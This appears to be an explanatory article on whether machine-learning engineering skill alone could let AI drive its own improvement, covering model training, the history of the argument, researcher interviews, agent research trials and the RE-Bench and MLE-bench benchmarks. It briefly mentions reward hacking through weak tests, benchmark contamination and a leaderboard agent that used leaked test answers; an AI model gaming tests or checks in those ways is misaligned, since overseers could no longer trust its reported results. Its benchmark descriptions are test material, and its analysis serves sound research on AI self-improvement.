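# Machine-Learning Engineering Skill as the Narrow Domain That Drives AI Self-Improvement

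## How AI models are built, and the argument from coding skill

Machine-learning engineering is the work of building, training, debugging, speeding up and testing machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a person. Engineers do most of this work by writing and running code. Large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also write and run code. Some researchers and forecasters therefore argue that a model specialised in programming is specialised in the task that produces better models, and that it could drive the improvement of AI without surpassing people at much else. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on what people at an AI company do when they make a model.

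### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Even modest models have billions of them. Training a model means searching for good values for its parameters.

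The work starts with data. Engineers gather web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates, discard poor-quality pages and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. *Understanding AI*, a plain-language guide, points out that the programmers' rule of "garbage in, garbage out" applies here. Each step is a program that, for a large model, has to run over trillions of tokens.

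The next step is pre-training. The parameters start at random values. A training program feeds the model a batch of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The program calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the average loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, this loop runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months.

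After pre-training, a model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. Post-training makes it more reliable at both. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, defines as training on many examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run code against a set of tests. Code suits this training because scoring is automatic and takes few resources, though a badly written test will also reward a program that passes without solving the problem.

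Throughout development, engineers evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to look for gains, regressions and dangerous abilities. Evaluation takes care because a model will score too well if its training data included the test questions.

All of this depends on infrastructure. No single chip can hold a frontier model in training, so engineers divide the parameters and the data among thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) and write the code that synchronizes them. Chips fail during training runs, so the system has to save its state often enough that one failure loses minutes of work rather than days.

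Outsiders know the outline of this procedure better than its details. According to Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, the large developers regularly published their methods until about the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and then began treating them as trade secrets. Arize names Microsoft's 109-page report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 as an exception. Because of this secrecy, much of the evidence on how AI research is now done comes from companies' accounts of their own work.

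### One improvement, from idea to adoption

Most progress from one model to the next comes from small improvements, and a faster attention kernel is a typical one. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from the others. For a text of *n* tokens, it computes an *n* × *n* table of scores, turns each row into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average information from the tokens. A kernel is the low-level program that runs this kind of calculation on a GPU.

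At 8,192 tokens, the table holds about 67 million scores, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and the model computes many such tables in every layer. A straightforward kernel writes the whole table to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to compute the weights, writes the weights out, and reads them back for the average. The arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for data.

An engineer can avoid writing the table out by having the kernel process it in blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. To turn a score into a weight, the kernel exponentiates it and divides by the sum over the entire row, but that sum is not known until the last block. The kernel therefore keeps a running sum, along with a running maximum that stops the exponentials from growing too large for the number format. Whenever a new block raises the maximum from *m* to *m′*, the kernel multiplies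 the sum and the partial average by e^(*m* − *m′*). The final answer is mathematically the same as if the table had been written out. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, works this way.

Next the engineer writes the code, including a second routine for the backward pass, the stage of training that calculates how to change the parameters. They then test it against the slow version on random inputs and awkward text lengths, allowing for tiny rounding differences, and time it on the real hardware. After that, they train two small models on the same data from the same starting values, one with the old kernel and one with the new. The two loss curves should be nearly identical. If they are, the team merges the code and watches the first days of the next big run for anything odd.

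Suppose attention took a fifth of the time of each training step and the new kernel doubles its speed. Each step then takes nine-tenths as long as before, so the same chips do about 11 per cent more training in the same time. The gain is modest because the other four-fifths of the step have not changed.

A new data filter follows the same path, except that the team has no slow, trustworthy version to check it against, because nobody knows in advance which web pages a model is better off without. The code may be simple, such as a classifier that scores each page and a rule that drops the low scorers. To test the filter, the team has to train models with and without it at several sizes, since a filter that helps a small model may deprive a large one of rare material. The team also has to repeat the runs from different random starts, since chance alone can produce a difference as large as the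 one it hopes to find. Then somebody decides whether the gain is real and whether it justifies a bigger trial.

Most AI research follows the same steps, according to Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series he wrote after leaving OpenAI. Researchers try an idea at small scale and extrapolate with scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. They then do larger validation runs, which use a lot of computing power, before the final pre-training. Small trials can produce important results. He notes that the original Transformer, the basis of nearly all of today's language models, needed only eight GPUs for a few days.

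### Engineering, judgement and agents

The kernel and the filter require different abilities, but writing, testing and speeding up either one is machine-learning engineering. This is part of software engineering, which covers writing and maintaining programs of any kind, but it makes added demands. A bug in a payroll program tends to cause a crash or a wrong figure, while a bug in a training program may produce no error and only make the model somewhat worse, and the engineer may need an expensive run to find out. Aschenbrenner counts fixing an implementation bug among the biggest breakthroughs of the past decade. He means the step between two generations of scaling laws, which changed how developers divide their resources between a model's size and its data.

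Deciding to try the filter, and then whether to believe the result, takes research judgement, which is the ability to choose problems and experiments well and to tell which results to trust. Researchers often call it "research taste". Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept proposing experiments, which the supervisor said were unnecessary because he could already predict the outcomes. The supervisor had developed that sense over years of running experiments. AI R&D is all the work that produces better models, including engineering and research judgement as well as experiments and data.

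The same anecdote shows why judgement is worth money. Every experiment uses compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, so a researcher who skips the hopeless experiments gets more out of the same chips.

A language model by itself only produces text. To do engineering, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for searching among solutions. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. A language model that works this way towards a goal over many steps is called an agent. An agent working on the attention kernel would write a first version, compile it, read the error messages, fix the errors, measure its speed and try again.

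An agent that delivers a faster kernel has improved an AI system, but that alone is not recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that a system may optimise something repeatedly without becoming any better at optimising. They find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but they do not find reliably accelerating self-improvement.

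### Where the argument comes from

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a very gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it is constructed, and asking it to design a larger and cheaper machine. He guessed 1978 as the date.

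The widely cited version came a few years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones. In this argument, the machine excels at design because it excels at every intellectual activity. Good also expected it to need great skill with ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly. He did not suggest here that a machine skilled only at design would be enough.

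Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, made that suggestion. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again. He called source code "the natural domain of AI". People have a visual cortex but evolved no equivalent for programming, so they write programs the way a blind painter might paint, one dot at a time. An AI could have a "codic cortex", a sense for code as direct as sight. Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that an AI with this sense might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence.

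Yudkowsky did not hold the whole modern argument. In the same paper he wrote that a seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, and that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In a mailing-list post of February 2002 he guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence and only 10 per cent into self-improvement. The codic cortex also did not include judgement; he explained in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) that it would notice features of code but would not translate goals into designs.

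Even the limited claim met resistance. *Singularity and the codic cortex*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with emerging technologies, grants that machines can do the bookkeeping in programming faster than people. It argues that the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program has to deal with. To improve its own code significantly, an AI would have to do this better than a whole community of specialists, so the essay considers it unlikely that the part of its mind used for programming would be far better than the rest. One piece of the essay's evidence is now outdated. It cites a researcher's view that earlier attempts at automatic programming failed because no machine could take a specification in plain English without general AI, but language models now take such specifications every day. They may be able to do so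 only because their abilities are broad, so the objection still has some force.

Aschenbrenner gave the argument its current form. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote. A robot that repairs pipes or a laboratory that runs itself would be hard to build, but AI researchers work at computers. He described their job as a fairly simple cycle of reading the literature, thinking of questions, writing experiments and interpreting the results. He thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and that companies could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. With so many researchers, a decade of such progress, or a factor of 100,000, might take one year.

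He does list obstacles, and considers limited compute for experiments the most important, though he expects automated researchers to use the same chips at least ten times as effectively. Another is the long tail of the job, because once 70 per cent of the work is automated, the remaining 30 per cent soon limits progress. He takes the job to be narrow, but the workers he has in mind are hardly narrow themselves. He places them after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and tells his readers not to picture 100 million junior software engineers. The claim that the worker could also be narrow goes beyond what he wrote.

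### The five premises

Put together from these parts, the argument that engineering skill alone could drive AI's self-improvement has five premises.

1. AI research is largely done in code. If most of the effort that separates one model from the next goes into programs like the kernel and the filter, an excellent programmer can do most of the work.
2. Models can become very good at that work. This means machine-learning engineering in particular, with its silent bugs and expensive tests, and good marks on ordinary programming exercises do not settle it.
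3. They can do so without broad superhuman ability. A specialised model, one with extra training on machine-learning engineering, could reach the required level while remaining no better than people, or worse, at persuasion, biology or military planning.
4. More of this skill yields better models sooner. Engineering must be something that holds progress back. If compute or judgement is the tighter limit, extra engineers add little, whether they are human or not.
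5. Better models are better at the same work, so gains compound. Each round must also yield enough to keep the next from petering out, a condition that economic models of research make exact.

The argument can fail in part. If only the fifth premise is false, AI research speeds up, perhaps a great deal, and then settles at the new pace. Yudkowsky described a similar stage, in which an AI has taken over a significant share of the programming but the human programmers' creativity still drives almost all the progress. If only the third premise is false, AI could still improve itself, but the systems that did so would be broadly capable, so a developer who limited a model to programming would get neither the acceleration nor its risks.

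## How much of AI research is code

The first premise, that AI research is largely a matter of code, can be read in two ways. It could mean that researchers work through code. This is nearly always true, since they cannot train a model, filter a dataset or test an idea without running a program, but it gives the argument little support. Novelists do almost all their work by typing, and faster typing would not give the world many more good novels. The premise could also mean that writing and fixing code is the slow or difficult part of research, in which case an excellent programmer could make most of the improvements that separate one model from the next. Whether this second reading is true depends on how researchers spend their time and what has held them up in the past.

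### The tasks behind a new model

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. It is too coarse for AI research. Its closest entry covers computer scientists in general, and the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. The tasks come from the literature and brainstorming. Envisioning, a website on emerging technology, gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

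Judging by the names, only Build is mainly about writing programs, though it may well take more hours than several of the others together. The boundaries are also blurry. Run includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping finished models available to users. People do most of this by typing commands, but someone monitoring a run also has to judge whether a jump in the loss is a fault or a temporary fluctuation.

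The table arranges some typical tasks by how far skill at coding settles the result.

| | Task | Part done in code | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly coding** | Speeding up a kernel | Nearly all of it | Little, since the target is clear: same output, less time |
| | Repairing a crashed training job | Reading logs, testing settings, patching the program | Knowing the system |
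| **Done through code, but dependent on judgement** | Filtering training data | Writing and running the filter | Deciding what good data is, and whether a small trial will hold at full size |
| | Designing an evaluation | Writing the tasks and the scoring | Deciding which ability is worth measuring |
| | Interpreting an experiment | Plotting and rerunning | Telling a real gain from chance |
| **Mostly outside code** | Collecting human feedback | Building the rating tool | Recruiting people, instructing them, and their opinions |
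| | Buying data and chips | Very little | Money, contracts, suppliers and electricity |
| | Setting goals | Very little | What the company wants the model to be good at |

The last three tasks matter too. Chips limit how many experiments a company can run, and even a perfect programmer can only use the existing chips more efficiently. Human feedback is harder to classify because automatic graders can replace people when an answer can be checked, but not easily when the goal is an answer people like.

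Epoch AI also graded each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large chunks of the task while a person makes the decisions, and a 5 means it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these grades quite subjective, and a simple count of automated tasks would treat trivial and vital tasks alike. Epoch AI also warns that future systems might improve AI in ways that look nothing like today's research, which a list of human tasks would miss. Anthropic has since graded its own research work in a similar way.

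### Where researchers' time goes

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities about how long their tasks take. They described a cycle of work much like Aschenbrenner's. Six emphasised planning and hypotheses, which from their descriptions seemed to take little time compared with carrying out the ideas. All eight said engineering and debugging mattered and could take very long, and this remained true as they became more senior and took on planning and management.

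Owen then showed them sample tasks and asked what would change if an AI could do them alone. One task was to replace a model's attention with sparse attention, in which each token uses information from only some of the others, and then fine-tune and test the result. A participant who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention thought that an AI able to do this would automate 60 per cent of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight expected AI that could pass such tests to take over a substantial part of their working hours, perhaps half. The other two objected that their work depended on harder and more open-ended problems.

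The disagreement probably comes more from the projects these people happened to have worked on than from AI itself. The figures are rough impressions from eight people, and the line between planning and engineering was unclear, since thinking of a hypothesis overlaps with designing the experiment to test it. Still, nobody in the group described engineering as a minor part of the job. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the full account of the interviews, adds that participants thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

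One participant raised a problem that is easy to miss when coding and judgement are treated separately. If an agent tries a method from a paper and reports that it failed, the researcher has to decide whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. More reliable coding therefore gives researchers better evidence for their judgements. Similarly, the sceptic who expected to save hours or days said that an AI that could find silent bugs would be "infinitely more useful".

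The interviews are from August 2024, when AI tools mostly suggested short pieces of code. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result now take almost no human time, although they still take compute. If that is even roughly right, coding may no longer be the slow part of research, even if it was in 2024. As agents take over the engineering, the remaining tasks take up more of researchers' time and begin to limit how fast research goes.

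### Inspiration and perspiration

The same essay contains the best-known recent defence of the first premise. Anthropic divides building a frontier model into engineering and research, where research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. It concedes that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals. It then considers the natural objection that choosing what to work on matters most, so an AI without this ability could assist research but not drive it.

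Favaro and Clark answer that "eureka" moments, such as the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models, are rare and arrive years apart. In between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude now does well. They cite Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, and add that machines are taking over more and more of the perspiration. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, they argue, each person could steer far more work than before. They also suggest that AI might eventually acquire taste, just as it learned to explain jokes.

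Most improvements are small, and a company that finds fifty like the faster kernel in a year will have a better model without anybody having had a great idea. But incremental improvements can still require judgement, and the success of the data filter depends largely on it. Edison's percentages measure effort, and a step's share of the effort is a poor guide to how much the result depends on that step.

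More engineering can make up for weak judgement, but it takes more compute. Suppose a team tries twenty ideas and two of them work. If agents let it try forty ideas of the same quality, it can expect four successes. A researcher with better taste might get four successes from twenty ideas, using half as much compute on experiments. Anthropic says that large-scale progress is mostly a function of tools and resources, because they determine how many experiments developers can run and how fast. That fits the perspiration argument, but it also implies that much of the perspiration comes from chips rather than code.

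### What held back past advances

History provides at least a rough test of both sides' claims in this dispute. If engineering is the limit, an advance should arrive soon after somebody has the idea and finishes the code, whereas if ideas are the limit, the code should be easy to write once the idea exists.

The Transformer fits the second pattern better. Earlier translation models processed a sentence one word after another, and researchers had been adding attention to them since 2014. In 2017 a team at Google dropped the word-by-word processing and relied on attention instead, which let the chips process all the words of a training sentence at once. Eight GPUs were enough, so compute was no great obstacle. In its contribution note, the team credited two members with a new codebase that greatly improved the results and "massively" accelerated the research. The work needed both the idea of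 dropping the older machinery and good code, which let the team try many versions until one worked well.

Mixture-of-experts models, the other eureka moment on Anthropic's list, fit the perspiration argument surprisingly well. In these models, a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, so the model can have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token. Researchers published the basic idea in 1991, but it became common in large language models only decades later, after engineers had worked out how to spread tokens evenly among the subnetworks and move data between chips quickly enough.

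Research on scaling laws is only partly a matter of code. Researchers at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that developers should spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. A DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow in proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same compute. The DeepMind team attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each parameter adjustment changes during training. The OpenAI team had not matched it to the length of each run. Later researchers have pointed to other details of the OpenAI set-up. Aschenbrenner called the correction a bug fix, and the code change is small, but finding it required doubting a result that the field had accepted, and proving it took hundreds of training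 runs.

Using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning was an old idea, and the method that worked was simple. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described training a large model by having it write out long attempts at mathematics and programming problems and rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt on a demanding mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek also tried more elaborate methods, such as scoring each step of the reasoning, but abandoned them. The same training did much less for a smaller model. Earlier efforts probably lacked a base model strong enough to reach some right answers by itself, and such a model is expensive to train. Running so many long attempts on thousands of chips is also a serious engineering problem.

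Engineering mattered in all of these cases, but a shortage of code was never the only obstacle. Famous advances are also a biased sample, because people remember ideas better than the thousands of fixes in between. So these cases are evidence against the strong claim that code is what holds research back, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that better engineering would make many advances happen sooner.

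### Choosing the next step

The perspiration argument would be safer if models also had good judgement, and Anthropic tested a small part of this. Its staff reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn from which the session later recovered. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what each would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

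Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat it 64 per cent of the time. But the researchers' choices in this test were known to be poor, so the earlier model's suggestions were rated about even with poor human ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and machine judgement. It reports in a footnote that in another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

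If the researcher goes astray in a fraction *q* of all moments, the model wins overall with a frequency of about 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*), which exceeds one half only when *q* is above about 0.68. By this measure, a model that always overruled the researcher would do more harm than good unless the researcher were wrong more than two-thirds of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, since Anthropic gives the 20 per cent figure for its models in general and real moments do not fall neatly into two groups.

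The test is better evidence of progress between models than of how capable they are in absolute terms. All of them faced the same 129 moments, and the gain of 13 percentage points took five months. The second set of moments also provides a check on the judge, which evidently did not always favour suggestions from models like itself. But a judge that knows how the session ended may reward a lucky suggestion. Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such next steps, which is plausible for finding out why a run crashes. The test does not cover choices such as which problem to spend six months on, where a person has no session history to go by.

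### Agents with a research question of their own

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. Most tests of AI research ask for a better score on a fixed measure, which leaves out deciding what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the field's leading conferences, and asked the original authors to grade the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but conference reviewing is partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

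One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets, becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. The alarm had to work without the correct answers and not go off when a change in the data didn't reduce accuracy.

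Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own virtual machine, web access, GPU credits and $3,000 to spend on model use. The team gave the agents five days and later extended the deadline to six. It also patched a bug in the scaffold and asked the agents to rewrite their papers, whose prose was nearly unreadable.

The agents managed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. The scaffold bug was the only technical obstacle that needed a human. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

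Both papers still failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits received a 2 and the paper on the alarm a 1. The graders praised parts of the work, including the literature reviews and the agents' opening ideas, which resembled their own first approaches. The problems came later. The agent working on traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, based on small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could outperform existing methods. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this step "a huge leap".

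The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, so lack of feedback does not explain the failure. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money does not explain it either. They could build and run an experiment but were poor at deciding what a failed one had shown, a skill that is close to the definition of research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some point to missing creativity, others to faulty reasoning or getting locked into an early conclusion.

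To check whether the scaffold had caused the first agent's weaknesses, the researchers repeated the question about the alarm with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It did find a dataset with real changes, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Otherwise, the two agents had much the same weaknesses.

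Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues also state that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they published the reviews, and the faults described there are not matters of taste. Results like this can also become outdated quickly. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models.

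The harder question for the first premise is how much these failures matter to a company that wants a better model. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising a score that somebody has already defined. A nearly identical set-up with an older model had earlier built and released an iPhone app without help. If most of the work at a frontier company resembles the app or the faster kernel, with a target that a program can check, agents could do much of it once somebody had picked the targets, even if they remained bad at NeurIPS-style research.

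## RE-Bench and MLE-bench: measuring machine-learning engineering

The agents that failed as researchers still managed the engineering, which is all the second premise is about. Two benchmarks provide most of the evidence for that premise. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, but human experts attempted the same ones under time limits. MLE-bench has 75 tasks and compares agents with people who entered public competitions, in many cases years earlier. Scores on both have risen steeply since 2024 because of better scaffolds as well as better models. However, the agent with the highest score on the MLE-bench leaderboard used leaked test answers.

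### Seven tasks and 61 experts

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, released RE-Bench in November 2024 (Wijk et al., 2024). The benchmark has seven environments. In each, a person or AI agent gets a computer, a goal and a starting point, and a program scores the result.

| Environment | Task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script (one that trains an existing model further) run faster without changing what it does | Running time |
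| Optimise a Kernel | Write a GPU kernel that computes running totals over a very long list | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of token representations has been scrambled | Loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without some basic operations, such as division | Loss |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from small runs only | Quality of the prediction |
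| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot | Share of comparisons won against other chatbots |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontests | Write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the Rust language | Share of problems solved |

Seconds, losses and win rates cannot be averaged directly, so METR rescales each result so that the starting solution scores 0 and an expert's strong reference solution scores 1. Solutions better than the reference score above 1.

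In RE-Bench's Optimise LLM Foundry task, the training script takes about 300 seconds at the start, and the reference solution takes 94. An engineer would first time each stage to find the slow ones. The GPUs may be waiting while the program prepares data, or exchanging more numbers than necessary. Each fix must leave the trained model as it was, which rules out shortcuts such as training on fewer examples. METR scores the logarithm of the running time, so a version that takes *t* seconds earns ln(300/*t*) ÷ ln(300/94). Cutting the time from 300 to 168 seconds earns half a point, and cutting it from 168 to 94 earns another half, because each step reduces the running time by 44 per cent.

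Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model cut the script's runtime to 47 seconds, which the company describes as double the human baseline score. The script runs twice as fast as the reference solution, but its score on METR's logarithmic scale is about 1.6, not 2.

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts to measure human performance. The experts included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading universities. They made some progress in 82 per cent of the attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24 per cent. A score of 1 is therefore very good for a day's work, but people can score higher.

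### Two hours, eight hours and 32 hours

With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the human experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours.

An agent could split its time budget across several attempts. With eight hours, it could make sixteen half-hour attempts, each from a fresh start, and METR counted the best. The 32-hour figure for people is also the best result from several separate eight-hour attempts.

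Agents had two advantages when time was short. They could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, who probably spent much of the first two hours reading the code. They could also make many attempts. If a short attempt has a 5 per cent chance of producing something excellent, the chance that at least one of sixteen independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent. This only helps when a program can score the attempts and pick out the best, because otherwise somebody would have to read all sixteen.

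Over longer periods, the experts gained more from each additional hour than the agents did. A person who spends a morning finding out why an approach fails can use that knowledge in the afternoon, while an agent starting a fresh attempt has none of it. Giving agents longer attempts did not fully solve the problem. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's test of the AIDE scaffold with OpenAI's o1-preview. The agent led for about six hours before the people caught up. It did badly where the codebase was larger or where one improvement required several steps, and on the Rust task it tended to repeat small patches instead of looking for a new strategy.

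The kernel task was an exception, with an agent finding a faster solution than any of the nine experts who tried. That task suits an agent unusually well because the program is short, the test is quick and the score is unambiguous.

### RE-Bench scores in 2026

Models have since passed the reference solutions on average. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company omits the two environments that need internet access and gives the agent sixteen two-hour attempts at each of the other five, or 32 hours per environment. For most tasks, only the best attempt counts. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and its successor averaged 1.27 in February 2026.

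If 24 per cent of expert attempts reach the reference, the chance that at least one of four attempts does so is 1 − 0.76⁴, or about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because it treats all tasks as equally hard, which they are not. Still, it suggests that four experts with 32 hours between them would often reach a score of 1 as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have closed the gap that existed in 2024, but its average score does not put it far ahead of strong engineers.

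In the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent doesn't see its score until the end, so it cannot try many answers and keep the best. Google DeepMind therefore averages over all attempts. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the score of the Gemini 2.5 models on this task, which is modest evidence that progress doesn't come only from trying more often.

Results from single runs show a similar pattern. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* data set classifies each run in METR's published logs as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 97 per cent of its runs, compared with 62 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 38 per cent for GPT-5 and 1 per cent for o1-preview. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 35 per cent. That is consistent with its average score of 1.04 in Google DeepMind's tests, because a model that succeeds in a third of its runs will almost always succeed at least once in sixteen.

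The data set does not define how good a result must be to count as a success, and with seven tasks the percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model specialised in coding, scored 25 per cent, well below GPT-5. It is unlikely to be a worse engineer than GPT-5, so the scaffold, chance or some other feature of the set-up probably affected the scores. A score of 97 per cent also leaves this pass-or-fail version almost no room to measure improvement, and developers have released stronger models since.

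Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench as an early warning that AI is nearing the level at which it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The company reasons that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. In February 2026 it still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold. A score above the expert reference no longer provides that reassurance, though it also doesn't show that a model can do the rest of a researcher's job.

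### Seventy-five Kaggle competitions

MLE-bench, from OpenAI, covers a wider range of tasks than RE-Bench but has less control over the human comparison. Its tasks come from Kaggle, a website where companies and researchers set machine-learning problems and competitors try to build the most accurate model. To build MLE-bench, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 completed competitions, excluded those Kaggle had vetted less strictly for quality, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The tasks include classifying photographs, predicting how mRNA vaccines break down and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

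MLE-bench grades difficulty by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. The 22 Low competitions take under two hours, the 38 Medium ones take two to ten, and the 15 High ones take more than ten. The Low group also serves as a cheaper version of the benchmark called Lite.

An agent gets the competition's description and data and must submit a file of predictions. It has 24 hours, 36 processor cores, 440 gigabytes of memory and one A10, a fairly modest GPU. It can check the file's format but not its score. It must train a model to make the predictions instead of writing them from its own knowledge, and it may not look up other people's solutions.

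OpenAI then ranks the agent on the competition's original leaderboard as if it had taken part. The main result is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that would have earned at least bronze. In a competition with 2,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 200 and gold a place in the top 14. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40 per cent earn at least bronze, so some medals are much easier to earn than others.

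The comparison with people has errors in both directions. Human competitors often had weeks or months, and only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. But the agents can use methods that did not exist at the time of the competitions. Lite includes a contest to tell dogs from cats and another, from 2013, to recognise whale calls, and an engineer can now start from a large network already trained on millions of images or sounds. Kaggle also often keeps its test answers secret, so OpenAI had to make new test sets from the public training data.

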